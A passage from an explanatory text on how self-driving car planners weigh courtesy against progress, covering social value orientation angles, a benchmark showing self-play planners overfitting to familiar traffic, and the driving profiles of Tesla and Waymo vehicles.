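The car's behavior also depends on which alternative the designer chooses. In another test, a driver wanted to turn right onto a road as the car approached from the left. If the alternative was that the car kept its speed, the car went first, since the driver would have had to slow down anyway. If the alternative was that the car helped or was not there at all, the car slowed down and let the driver go. By choosing the alternative, the designer in effect decides who has the right of way, which traffic law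 usually settles.

Courtesy to one driver can also inconvenience another. When the courtesy weight λ_c was high enough, the car in one simulation backed up to block a third vehicle so that the favoured driver could pass undisturbed. Sun and colleagues admit that this may not be practical on a real road, and that being courteous to many people at once is harder. They also say λ_c is hard to set. Fitting it to human driving made the simulated lane changes more realistic, but people may want a different level of courtesy from a car than from a human driver. They suggest that a car without passengers could be more courteous than a human driver.

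Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, express the weight as an angle φ (phi), borrowed from social psychology:

utility = cos φ × own reward + sin φ × the other driver's reward

When φ is 0°, only the driver's own reward counts; at 45° both drivers' rewards count equally, and at 90° only the other driver's counts. At −45° the driver is competitive and gains from the other's loss. The other driver's weight relative to one's own is tan φ, so a λ_c of 1.36 corresponds to about 54°, slightly past the 45° of equal weighting.

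The angle also helps to predict what the other driver will do. Suppose that braking for a waiting car would delay the driver on the main road by three seconds and save the waiting car ten. If only delay matters, the driver makes room when 10 × sin φ is greater than 3 × cos φ, which is true for angles above about 17°. A purely selfish driver does not make room, but will still brake to avoid hitting a car that has already pulled out. A planner that models everyone as selfish will therefore predict that other drivers won't make room while it waits but will brake if it pulls out.

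Schwarting and colleagues' software estimates φ while the car is driving. It predicts the other vehicle's path for several values of this angle and favours the value whose path best matches what the vehicle does. On 92 recorded motorway merges, this reduced the error in predicted positions by 25 percent compared with a model that ignored interaction. A model that included interaction but treated everyone as selfish reduced the error by only 5 percent, so most of the gain came from allowing for different attitudes. Merging drivers were more competitive than the drivers they merged with.

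Even with better predictions, the designer has to choose φ for the car. Schwarting and colleagues suggest that φ could be a user setting or change with the situation, for example by making the car more competitive during a merge.

### Planners among unfamiliar drivers

A self-play policy learns how others react from copies of itself, so what it learns may apply only to those copies. Distelzweig and colleagues built their benchmark, BehaviorBench, largely to test this. It places a planner among several kinds of traffic, including the aggressive, normal and cautious vehicles from the earlier sections. Their penalty for low time-to-collision applies only to the vehicle ahead. The self-play planner they tested was trained without any penalty for closeness.

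The table compares it with PDM, a rule-based planner that predicts that every vehicle will keep its current speed for the next four seconds. The 1,000 scenes come from recordings chosen for their dense traffic, merges and unprotected turns. Scores range from 0 to 100, and any failed run scores 0, as in the *CounterPlay* tests.

| Surrounding traffic | Self-play: score | At-fault collisions | Goals reached | PDM: score | At-fault collisions | Goals reached |
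|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play policy | 59.5 | 0.5% | 96.9% | 29.2 | 0.9% | 30.6% |
| Car-following model | 45.1 | 4.0% | 80.2% | 24.1 | 1.7% | 24.8% |
| Model imitating human drivers | 47.2 | 4.6% | 81.5% | 30.4 | 1.0% | 31.2% |
| Aggressive | 46.5 | 3.6% | 79.3% | 20.8 | 3.4% | 21.3% |
| Normal | 42.6 | 5.0% | 73.7% | 14.0 | 4.4% | 14.4% |
| Cautious | 40.1 | 5.1% | 69.6% | 8.4 | 6.9% | 8.7% |

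The self-play scores are averages over three training runs, while its collision and goal figures appear to come from one of them.

Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that self-play policies overfit to the drivers they train with. The second and third rows support this best. Among both car-following vehicles and vehicles that imitate human drivers, the self-play planner's collision rate was at least eight times as high as in the first row. For PDM, which had not trained with any other drivers, the rate was at most twice as high. Longer training did not steadily reduce the self-play planner's collision rate among car-following vehicles, even over 100 billion simulated steps.

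The last three rows are weaker evidence for overfitting, because PDM also did worse there and some of that traffic is harder to drive in. Perhaps surprisingly, both planners did worst among the most cautious vehicles, in collisions as well as in goals reached. Distelzweig and colleagues explain that yielding vehicles block PDM's way, and PDM cannot negotiate a way past or change lanes. The blocked overtakes in the Tartu tests were a similar standoff. A closeness cost that looks sensible for one car may work badly when every car on the road has it.

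Another experiment led to an explanation close to Trautman's argument. Distelzweig and colleagues built a hybrid that uses PDM until all of its candidate paths score zero, then switches to the self-play policy. The hybrid simulates the policy's eight most likely actions, with the other vehicles following fixed predictions. In the interactive scenes, the score gradually fell as the hybrid looked further than about one second ahead. Distelzweig and colleagues attribute this to the fixed predictions, because the further ahead the hybrid looks, the longer the simulated vehicles go without reacting to it, and the more conservative its choices become. In ordinary scenes, where vehicles interact less, looking further ahead made little difference.

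One solution is to train with a wide range of drivers, as GigaFlow did. Distelzweig and colleagues consider this approach highly effective but note that it needs a lot of training. Randomly weighted copies may also miss things people do, such as waving another driver through.

### Driving styles of cars on the road

Self-driving cars already in service face the same choice between timid and pushy driving, but there is little public evidence of how their makers settle it. Schwarting and colleagues cite an analysis of incidents in California, which found that human drivers had rear-ended the automated car in 57 percent of crashes, often because it behaved unexpectedly. Caution towards the vehicles ahead can therefore increase the risk of being hit from behind. But the figure dates from 2019 or earlier, and without a comparable one for human-driven cars, we can't tell how much of this risk was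 due to the automation.

Tesla lets the driver choose a driving style. An early version of its Full Self-Driving software, which a driver must supervise, offered Chill, Average and Assertive profiles. In Assertive, the car followed other vehicles more closely and changed lanes more often. Versions released in 2025 added a slower profile called Sloth and a faster one called Mad Max.

Some of the early profiles also allowed rolling stops. In early 2022 Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars because the software could take them through all-way-stop junctions at up to 5.6 mph without stopping. According to the recall report filed with NHTSA, the car did this only if it detected no moving vehicles, pedestrians or cyclists nearby and the speed limits on all the roads were 30 mph or less. Tesla removed the feature with a software update. These conditions look more like a hand-written rule than the result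 of a weight on progress. The law requires a full stop even when no one is near, and a penalty for closeness would not enforce that at an empty junction.

Waymo has moved towards more assertive driving in its robotaxis. In 2025 one of its product directors told the *Wall Street Journal* that the company was trying to make the cars "confidently assertive". This could be a reasonable correction, because a car that always gives way can hold up the traffic behind it and may never get through a busy junction. It could also mean that other drivers now have to brake more often.

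None of this shows what either company's reward function is, or whether a single reward function determines how the car drives. If a robotaxi starts taking gaps it used to pass up, its engineers may have lowered the penalty for closeness or raised the penalty for time. They may equally have left every weight alone and improved the prediction of who will yield, which was enough to make the waiting car go in the two-car example. They could also have changed a fixed rule or trained the car on different recordings. An outsider would need the software or a detailed account of the changes to tell which of these happened.
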